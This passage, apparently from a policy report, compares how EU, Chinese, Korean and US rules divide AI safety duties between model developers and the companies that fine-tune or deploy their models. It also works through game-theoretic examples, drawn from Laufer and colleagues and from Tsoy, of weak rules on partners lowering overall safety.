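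A company that offers its own model must complete a full filing, with information about the training data, safety tests and measures for blocking illegal content. A company whose app directly calls a model that has already been filed can use a simpler registration with the local office, and must show users which filed model the app uses. A company that fine-tunes the model generally can't use the simpler procedure. Ordinary localisation is therefore much more likely to cross this threshold than the EU's.

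The company that offers the service remains responsible for it after registration, even if another company developed the model. It must deal with illegal content, handle complaints and protect personal information. The interim rules treat it as the producer of the content its service generates.

The hypothetical operator couldn't take its Claude chatbot into China, because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude there and the simpler procedure requires a model that has already been filed. It would have to switch to a Chinese model such as Qwen and repeat its local tests. The Chinese system gives regulators a clear record of which model each app uses, which the EU does not collect for ordinary chatbots. But it also gives them control over political speech, because companies must block criticism the government considers subversive.

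### Developers and deployers in US law

The United States has no general federal law that divides safety duties between AI developers and deployers. Colorado passed the best-known state law on the subject in 2024. As passed, it covered AI used for important decisions about consumers, such as loans, jobs and housing. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and give deployers documents about the system's limits and known risks. Deployers had to assess the system's impact, manage its risks and tell consumers when it contributed to a decision against them. A company that intentionally and substantially modified a system counted as a developer.

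Colorado's legislators postponed the law to June 2026 and have revisited it more than once, so a company needs to check the current text before relying on this division of responsibility. The original version probably would not have covered the operator's fraud chatbot, because the chatbot makes no decisions about consumers.

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, puts its main duties on developers, who must publish safety information and report critical incidents to the state. A regional partner that only builds a product on a frontier model has no equivalent duties.

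The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill from September 2025, would create federal product liability for AI. It would make developers liable for defective designs and inadequate warnings, and would treat deployers as developers if they substantially modified or deliberately misused the system. Like the EU's directive, it would restrict contract terms that shift liability.

### Options for regulating companies that modify models

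Most localisation falls into a gap in the EU's rules, because the partner changes the model too little to become its provider and the product is not high-risk. Williams and colleagues set out three ways to deal with these partners.

Governments could directly regulate those who modify models. A regulator could then act against a company that had removed a model's safeguards, without waiting for the developer to take action. Honest companies would also know what testing the law required of them. Even from registration alone, regulators would learn who was modifying models, which they largely don't know now.

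The objection is partly about how many parties the law could cover. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which allows fine-tuning, grew from about 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to 18,000 by the end of that year, though many may never have modified a model. The law would cover both individuals and multinationals, and small companies would find it hardest to comply. Some would lack the access to fix a problem in the underlying model. There are also few verified cases of harm from modified models, although proving that a modification caused a particular harm is difficult.

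Another option is to make developers reduce the risks from modification. Developers are far fewer than their partners, have more money and already do some of this work. The law could require them to test how easily fine-tuning breaks their safeguards, check who their customers are, and specify which changes are dangerous. But most of these controls stop working once the weights are public. A developer that was held responsible for its partners' changes might ban fine-tuning or store everyone's conversations. It could also evade a rule that covered only developers by setting up a subsidiary to do the prohibited fine-tuning.

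Governments could instead leave the law on AI unchanged, issue voluntary guidance and clarify how negligence law applies. This would be quick and cheap, and negligence law can deal with risks that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. But an injured person has to prove which company was careless, and the companies hold the evidence.

Williams and colleagues favour guidance now, together with duties on developers. If harm continued, they would add direct rules for modifiers, but only for those working on a model that the law already regulated. The rules would apply to a company that had knowingly and significantly altered the safeguards, or had another reason to believe its changes could create unacceptable risks. The company would have to register and show either that its changes were safe enough or that it had reduced the risks.

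This would be a better criterion than compute for deliberate tampering, since it covers a company that removes refusals with ten examples. It works less well for the operator, which might weaken its chatbot's refusals in the local language without realising it and could avoid regulation by never testing for the damage. Requiring every partner that fine-tunes a model for the public to test it in the product's languages, before and after fine-tuning, would close this loophole. This would be much lighter than a model provider's full duties, especially if a public body supplied the questions.

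### The hypothetical operator under each regime

The table applies to an operator that fine-tunes a foreign developer's model on 5,000 conversations, sells the chatbot under its own name and serves customers in each place.

| Regime | Position in December 2026 | What the operator must do | What the model developer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models | In force | Nothing, because its fine-tuning is far below one third of the original compute | Document the model, inform downstream companies and, for systemic-risk models, report serious incidents |
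| EU AI Act, rules for ordinary systems | In force | Tell users they are dealing with an AI and mark generated content | Nothing for the operator's chatbot |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Nothing for fraud advice; if the bank uses the chatbot for loan decisions, help the bank comply unless it has ruled out such use | Agree in writing to help the provider of a high-risk system |
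| EU Product Liability Directive | For products placed on the market after 9 December | Compensate people for covered injuries from a defective chatbot, but not for purely financial losses | Share liability if a defect in the model made the chatbot defective |
| Korea's AI Basic Act | In force, with a grace period for fines | Tell users about generative AI and label its output; appoint a representative if it is foreign and large enough | Appoint a representative if large enough; meet extra safety duties for the largest models |
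| China's generative AI rules | In force | Switch to a filed Chinese model; register the app, or probably make a full filing if it fine-tunes the model | File the model before offering it to the public |
| Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024 | Text needs checking | Probably nothing, because the chatbot makes no important decisions about consumers | Probably nothing, for the same reason |
| California's frontier AI law | In force | Nothing | Publish safety information and report critical incidents, if the model is large enough |

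## How a duty on one party changes the other's effort

How much a company spends on safety depends partly on what the other companies in the chain must do. Suppose a government requires the hypothetical operator to guarantee that its chatbot resists fraudsters in the local language. The operator will spend more on filters and tests. But if the developer had planned to hire red-teamers who speak the language, it may now leave the problem to the operator. The chatbot becomes safer only if the operator's extra work improves safety more than the developer's withdrawal reduces it.

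Neither company fully sees the other's work. The operator can test the model's answers, but it doesn't know how much of the safety training was in the operator's language. The developer may not know that the operator has a filter. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses the term "accountability horizon" for a company's limited view of the chain beyond the firms it has contracts with. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar problem for users, who know best how they will use a system but may not know about weaknesses that companies further up the chain have found.

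### The cheapest preventer

A common principle in the economics of accident law is that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the harm at the lowest cost. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes this principle from Shavell (1987) and applies it to AI.

Suppose a jailbreak works on a model that 50 operators use. The developer could fix it for $200,000, or each operator could spend $20,000 on a filter, for a total of $1 million, so the developer should do the work. An operator can probably deal with this month's fake bank messages for less than the developer could, because one of its employees can add them to a list in an afternoon, while the developer would need someone to do this in every country.

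Similar reasoning applies to users. A comment on *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* argues that changing a design once is often easier than having every user stay constantly careful. Deliberate misuse is different, because users can avoid it with almost no effort, while designers must guard against people who adapt. On that view, the fraudster is the person who can most easily prevent a fake bank message. But fraudsters are hard to find and often can't repay their victims, so a duty on them alone protects few people.

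The principle is harder to apply when two companies must both act to prevent the harm. To recognise a fake message, the chatbot needs a model that understands the language and a current list of local frauds. The developer can supply the model most cheaply, and the operator can supply the list most cheaply. If the law makes only one of them liable, the other has less reason to do its part.

Partners may also wait for each other to pay for safety checks. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points out that one deployer's checking produces tools and safety knowledge that others can use, but that deployer pays the whole cost. If a local fraud test costs $100,000 and saves each of five operators $40,000, the test is worth $200,000 to them together, but none would pay for it alone.

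### A numerical example

A duty on the partner can make a product less safe. In a simple example, safety is the sum of the developer's and the partner's efforts, and each unit of effort costs 1. The developer chooses its effort first, and the partner sees that choice before making its own. The developer gains 2 for each unit of safety, up to 5 units. The partner gains 0.5 per unit, plus a fixed profit of 6 from selling the product.

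With no rule, the developer supplies 5 units, because each costs 1 and brings in 2. It earns 10 − 5 = 5. The partner supplies none, because a unit would cost it more than it would gain, and earns 6 + 2.5 = 8.5.

Now suppose the partner alone must guarantee 4 units. Safety falls from 5 units to 4, because the developer knows that the partner will have to supply whatever is missing. If the developer supplies nothing, the partner supplies 4, and the developer earns 2 × 4 = 8 instead of 5. The partner's profit falls to 6 + 2 − 4 = 4, which is still better than leaving the market.

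| Rule | Developer's effort | Partner's effort | Safety | Developer's profit | Partner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 8.5 |
| Partner must guarantee 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Partner must guarantee 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| Developer must supply 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 8.5 |
| Developer must supply 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| Developer must supply 5 and partner must guarantee 6 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 8 |

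Requiring the partner to supply a minimum of between 2.5 and 5 units lowers safety, because the developer then earns more by doing nothing. With a lower minimum, the developer would earn less than 5 by doing nothing, so it keeps supplying 5 units. A minimum of 6 raises safety to 6, but the partner supplies all of it.

A floor of 4 on the developer changes nothing, because the developer already supplies 5 units and can't count on the partner to replace them. A floor of 6 on the developer produces as much safety as a floor of 6 on the partner, but the developer pays for it. All three rules that reach 6 units reduce the companies' combined profit from 13.5 under no rule to 13, but they differ in who pays.

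### Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari's model

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that the same thing can happen under more general assumptions. In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East), Laufer compares the problem to food safety. If restaurants had to inspect every ingredient but their suppliers had no duties, the suppliers might relax their own checks.

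The model is a game between a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts the developer's AI to a particular field. A regulator first announces a minimum safety level for one or both of them. The developer then chooses how much safety and performance to build in. The specialist can add more of each before selling the product, and the two companies share the revenue. If either withdraws, both earn nothing.

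An earlier version of the paper also analyses a game with safety alone. If the developer contributes *d* and the specialist adds *p*, their profits are:

developer's profit = δ*r*(*d* + *p*) − *c*₀*d*²

specialist's profit = (1 − δ)*r*(*d* + *p*) − *c*₁*p*²

Here *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the developer's share of that revenue, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ set the companies' costs. Because costs rise with the square of effort, each additional unit of effort costs more than the last.

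With no rule, each company adds safety until a little more would cost as much as its own share of the extra revenue. The developer contributes δ*r*/2*c*₀ and the specialist contributes (1 − δ)*r*/2*c*₁. If *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ are all 1 and the companies split the revenue equally, each contributes 0.25, for a total of 0.5. The table applies the formulas to this case.

| Rule | Developer's effort | Specialist's effort | Safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
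|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must supply 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Specialist must reach 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer must supply 0.50 and specialist must reach 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

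With no rule, the specialist adds 0.25 whatever the developer does, so a developer that did less would end up with a less safe product and less revenue. But when the specialist must bring the product's safety up to 0.40, it has to make up for whatever the developer leaves out. A developer that does nothing then loses a little revenue but saves the entire cost of its safety effort.

A floor of 1 on the specialist alone also raises safety to 1, but leaves the specialist with no profit. Floors on both companies reach the same level and leave both better off than no rule. Each company pays the full cost of its own effort but receives only half the revenue that effort creates, so with no rule both do too little. Promising each other to do more would not fix this, because the specialist moves last and would profit from breaking its promise. The developer expects this, so it does less too. Binding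 floors on both companies solve this problem, a form of the prisoner's dilemma.

In the safety-only game, Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor on the specialist will backfire whenever both companies receive a share of the revenue. Such a floor must be lower than the level of safety the companies would have reached with no rule. In the equal-split case above, the harmful floors lie between 0.375 and 0.5. The range is narrower when the specialist gets more of the revenue.

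The version with performance also requires that neither safety nor performance make the other so much more expensive that a company would invest in only one of them. If the companies would have invested nothing in safety without a rule, the rule can't make them invest less.

A floor on the developer alone never backfires in this game, but floors on both companies can backfire if they are weak and fall mainly on the specialist. Letting the companies negotiate their revenue shares doesn't prevent this. Laufer and colleagues simulated 49,686 combinations of floors and revenue shares and found backfiring under all three bargaining methods they tried.

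The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026, according to Yildirim's (2026) article *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*. The article's title is broader than the result, which concerns weak rules aimed mainly at the specialist.

### Partners that would fill the gap anyway

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that a minimum safety rule never lowers safety in a similar game, whether the rule applies to the developer or to the firms that build on its model. The game has one developer and several competing firms. Only the firms pay for safety accidents, such as a chatbot giving unqualified legal advice, but the developer still has a reason to invest because it can negotiate higher fees for a safer model.

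Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' game, which simplifies costs and leaves out competition and detailed bargaining. The formulas suggest a more specific reason. The specialist in that game compensates for a weaker model only when a rule forces it to, whereas Tsoy's firms do so without a rule. Each firm has a target level of safety, beyond which more safety training would cost more than the accidents it prevented, and makes up whatever safety the developer has not supplied. A rule that requires less than the target changes nothing, so it gives the developer no new opportunity to save money.

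Whether a weak rule backfires may therefore depend on whether the partner would compensate for a weaker model anyway. A bank that has to refund every fraud victim probably would, but an operator that never hears from the victims might not.

In Tsoy's game, the developer may still invest too little, because bargaining gives it only part of the value its work creates for the firms. Competition, by contrast, generally makes the firms invest more than would maximise the industry's profits. A very strict rule could reduce profits so much that the developer leaves the market. The game assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks.

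### Reputation

A developer has a reason to keep investing in safety because it could lose future customers if a partner's product causes harm. In the numerical example, the developer's gain of 2 per unit could already include this effect on its reputation. With a floor of 4 on the partner, the developer would prefer to supply all 5 units itself only if its gain exceeded 5 per unit. It would have to put in 5 units of effort to raise safety from 4 to 5, because the partner would stop supplying its 4.

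Reputation probably matters more for a bundled app that carries the developer's name than for a chatbot sold under the operator's name. Developers also sell the same model in many countries, so if one small country regulated its operators, the developer would save little by weakening a model that all its other customers use. It could more easily cut back on work for that country alone, such as red-teaming in the local language.

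### Contracts that fix each side's effort

The two companies could also agree on how much each will do. Under the floor of 4, the developer gains 3 by supplying nothing, but the partner loses 4.5. The partner could pay the developer 4 to supply 5 units. The developer would then earn 9 instead of 8, the partner would earn 4.5 instead of 4, and safety would return to 5.

According to Coase's theorem, two parties who can bargain easily will adopt the cheapest solution, whichever of them is liable. *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* illustrates this with a steam train that sets fire to a farmer's crops. The farmer could prevent the fires by planting clover, which burns less easily. Suppose that is the cheapest solution. If the railway is liable, it can pay the farmer to plant clover. If the farmer bears the loss, the farmer will plant it anyway.

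A small operator usually has trouble bargaining with a large developer, and it can't check how much effort the developer makes. A contract could specify a result instead of a level of effort, such as a maximum attack success rate on a test in the operator's language. Laufer and colleagues considered only contracts that divide revenue in fixed proportions, so their findings don't show whether a contract like this would prevent backfiring. Even with a good contract, the companies may agree on less safety than a fraud victim would want, because the contract serves the companies that sign it.

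The result also depends on whether the partner can see the developer's effort. In the numerical example, the developer can do nothing because the partner will notice the gap and fill it. If the partner had to choose its effort without knowing the developer's, the developer could no longer count on this. The only outcome in which each company correctly predicts the other's choice would then be the original one, with 5 units from the developer and none from the partner.

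Real companies can wrongly predict each other's effort, though. If the developer expects the partner to supply 4 units of safety, it supplies only 1 itself. If the partner believes the model still has 5, it adds nothing, and safety falls to 1. The partner could discover the shortfall by testing the finished product.

### Partners that cannot repair the model

In both games, the partner can add as much extra safety as it needs. In practice, an operator that uses a model through an API can add filters but can't retrain the model to refuse. It also can't easily find weaknesses inherited from the model, as Laufer notes in Fast Company Middle East.

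Suppose the partner in the numerical example must guarantee 4 units but can supply only 3. The developer then has to supply 1, or the partner will leave the market. Safety still falls to 4. If the partner could not supply even 1 unit, the developer would earn more by supplying 5, as it did before the rule. A partner's limited capacity can therefore keep the rule from reducing safety, but only if the regulator enforces the rule and the developer needs the partner's business. A developer with 50 other partners might let this one leave.

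The result changes if neither company's effort works without the other's. Suppose safety equals the smaller of the two efforts instead of their sum, because a list of frauds is useless to a model that can't read the language. With no rule, the partner supplies no effort, so the developer supplies none either. If the partner must guarantee 4 units of safety, the developer has to supply 4 units of effort as well, because otherwise the partner can't comply, and safety rises from 0 to 4. Requiring a minimum effort from the developer alone would fail, because the partner would still do nothing. Before choosing whom to regulate, a government therefore needs to know whether the partner's work can replace the developer's or only complement it.

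Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning can make a model less safe, but their game also leaves out partners that do this. A duty on the developer alone would not catch damage the operator caused by training the model on its customer-service records, but a minimum standard for the finished product would, if the regulator tested the product in the right language.

### Evidence beyond theory

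No public study appears to measure whether a duty on partners has made an AI developer do less. Laufer and colleagues used theory partly because they considered it prohibitive to test every regulatory option in practice. Laufer also cautions that their game does not measure the effect of any existing law.

Some evidence bears on the games' assumptions. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* cites 2023 work by Widder and Nafus showing that guidelines for responsible AI often assume more central control than engineers have. This supports the idea that safety work can go undone when several companies are involved, but not the idea that regulation causes this.

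Developers' models also differ widely in how well they resist attacks in the same ten countries, as the XL-SafetyBench results showed. Differences in partners' legal duties are unlikely to explain this. The developers' own priorities, skills and reputations probably matter more, at least while most rules for partners are weak or not yet in force.

The EU's high-risk rules could be a better test from December 2027. Researchers could measure how well new models resist attacks in French and German before and after that date, and compare the change with the change in Japanese and Korean. If the models improved more slowly in the European languages, developers might be leaving work to their partners. However, developers in the EU already have some duties, which should make them less likely to do this. Finding no such effect in the EU would therefore be weak evidence about a country that regulates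 only the partners.
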